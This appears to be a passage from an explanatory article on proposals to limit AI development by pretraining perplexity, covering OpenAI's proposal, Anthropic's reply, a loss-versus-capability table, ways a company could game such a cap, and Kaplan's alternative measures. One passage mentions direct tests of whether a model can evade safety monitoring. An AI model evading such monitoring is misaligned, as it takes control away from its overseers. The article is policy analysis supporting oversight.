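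A cut-off is safer as a trigger for closer examination than as a final decision. In Google DeepMind's early-warning tests, a model that reaches the alert level gets a fuller assessment, but the alert alone does not establish that it has crossed the threshold. A false alarm then takes some expert time. Wrongly scoring a model below the cut-off is the more serious error, so the developer should set the cut-off low and also examine a random sample of the models below it.

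### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure for the much larger decision of how far AI developers should go before their safeguards catch up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Language models predict text one token at a time. If *p* is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, the usual definitions are:

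Loss = average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens

Perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

Pachocki proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a specific milestone. He saw publishing OpenAI's own figures as a first step, although the figures gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress.

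On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence can be relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and that passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards. OpenAI called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ".

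Perplexity is an appealing measure because, unlike a hacking benchmark, it has no top score at which models stop showing improvement. It also changes gradually and can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

### Kaplan's reply

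Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool", published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, and that companies could use the time to find better ways to train them.

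Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks such as writing code and learn from the results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
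|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Hacking results support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. In roughly the same period, the best models' success rate on apprentice tasks in AISI's tests rose from under 9% to 50%. The comparison is loose because AISI tested models from several developers, but it suggests that a limit on loss could have allowed a large increase in cyber capability.

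Pachocki had anticipated part of this criticism. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties he named. Loss is hard to compare between companies, it isn't tied to tests that people can act on, it omits advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Mowshowitz explains that companies divide text into tokens differently and use different data, which changes the loss even if the models are equally good.

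Larsen and colleagues also show how a company could cheat. A model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any perplexity limit. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but a company could also divide text in an unusual way or train its model to predict something other than the next token. It may then be unclear whether the company was cheating or had found a better method.

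### Whether an imperfect limit is worth having

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They reason that a limit that misses some progress can slow the rest, and that companies could improve the rule after adopting it. They worry most that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the limit or the others agreed to relax it, capabilities could jump.

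Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap might slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behave similarly, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov warns that they may not, especially since a cap would give companies a stronger reason to invest in other kinds of training.

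That incentive is the most serious objection. Kaplan argues that a cap could push companies toward smaller pretrained models with heavier and potentially less safe training afterward, and Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. Card-industry merchants had a similar reason to fix vulnerabilities that scored 4.0 or higher and leave the rest. An AI cap could make matters worse, because companies would shift their effort to the part of development that the cap doesn't measure.

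According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single cap with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is closer to SSVC, in which analysts answer several separate questions. The capability score would be weakened by its dependence on benchmarks that models may saturate. The monitoring tests are more useful for deciding whether to continue, because they directly test the safeguard that OpenAI's leaders also want to preserve.

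The two companies therefore disagree less than their dispute over one number suggests. Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside perplexity, and Kaplan accepts that loss is worth sharing. Their evidence supports using loss as one input and rules out using it alone.

Both proposals also need the practical details that CISA supplied for patches. Constantin reports that OpenAI's leaders did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Kaplan suggests placing outside auditors inside the companies to verify results on models that the public cannot use. A separate proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more specific about the action required. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Auditors could easily count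 the days, but they would first need an agreed way to tell which models had advanced the frontier.
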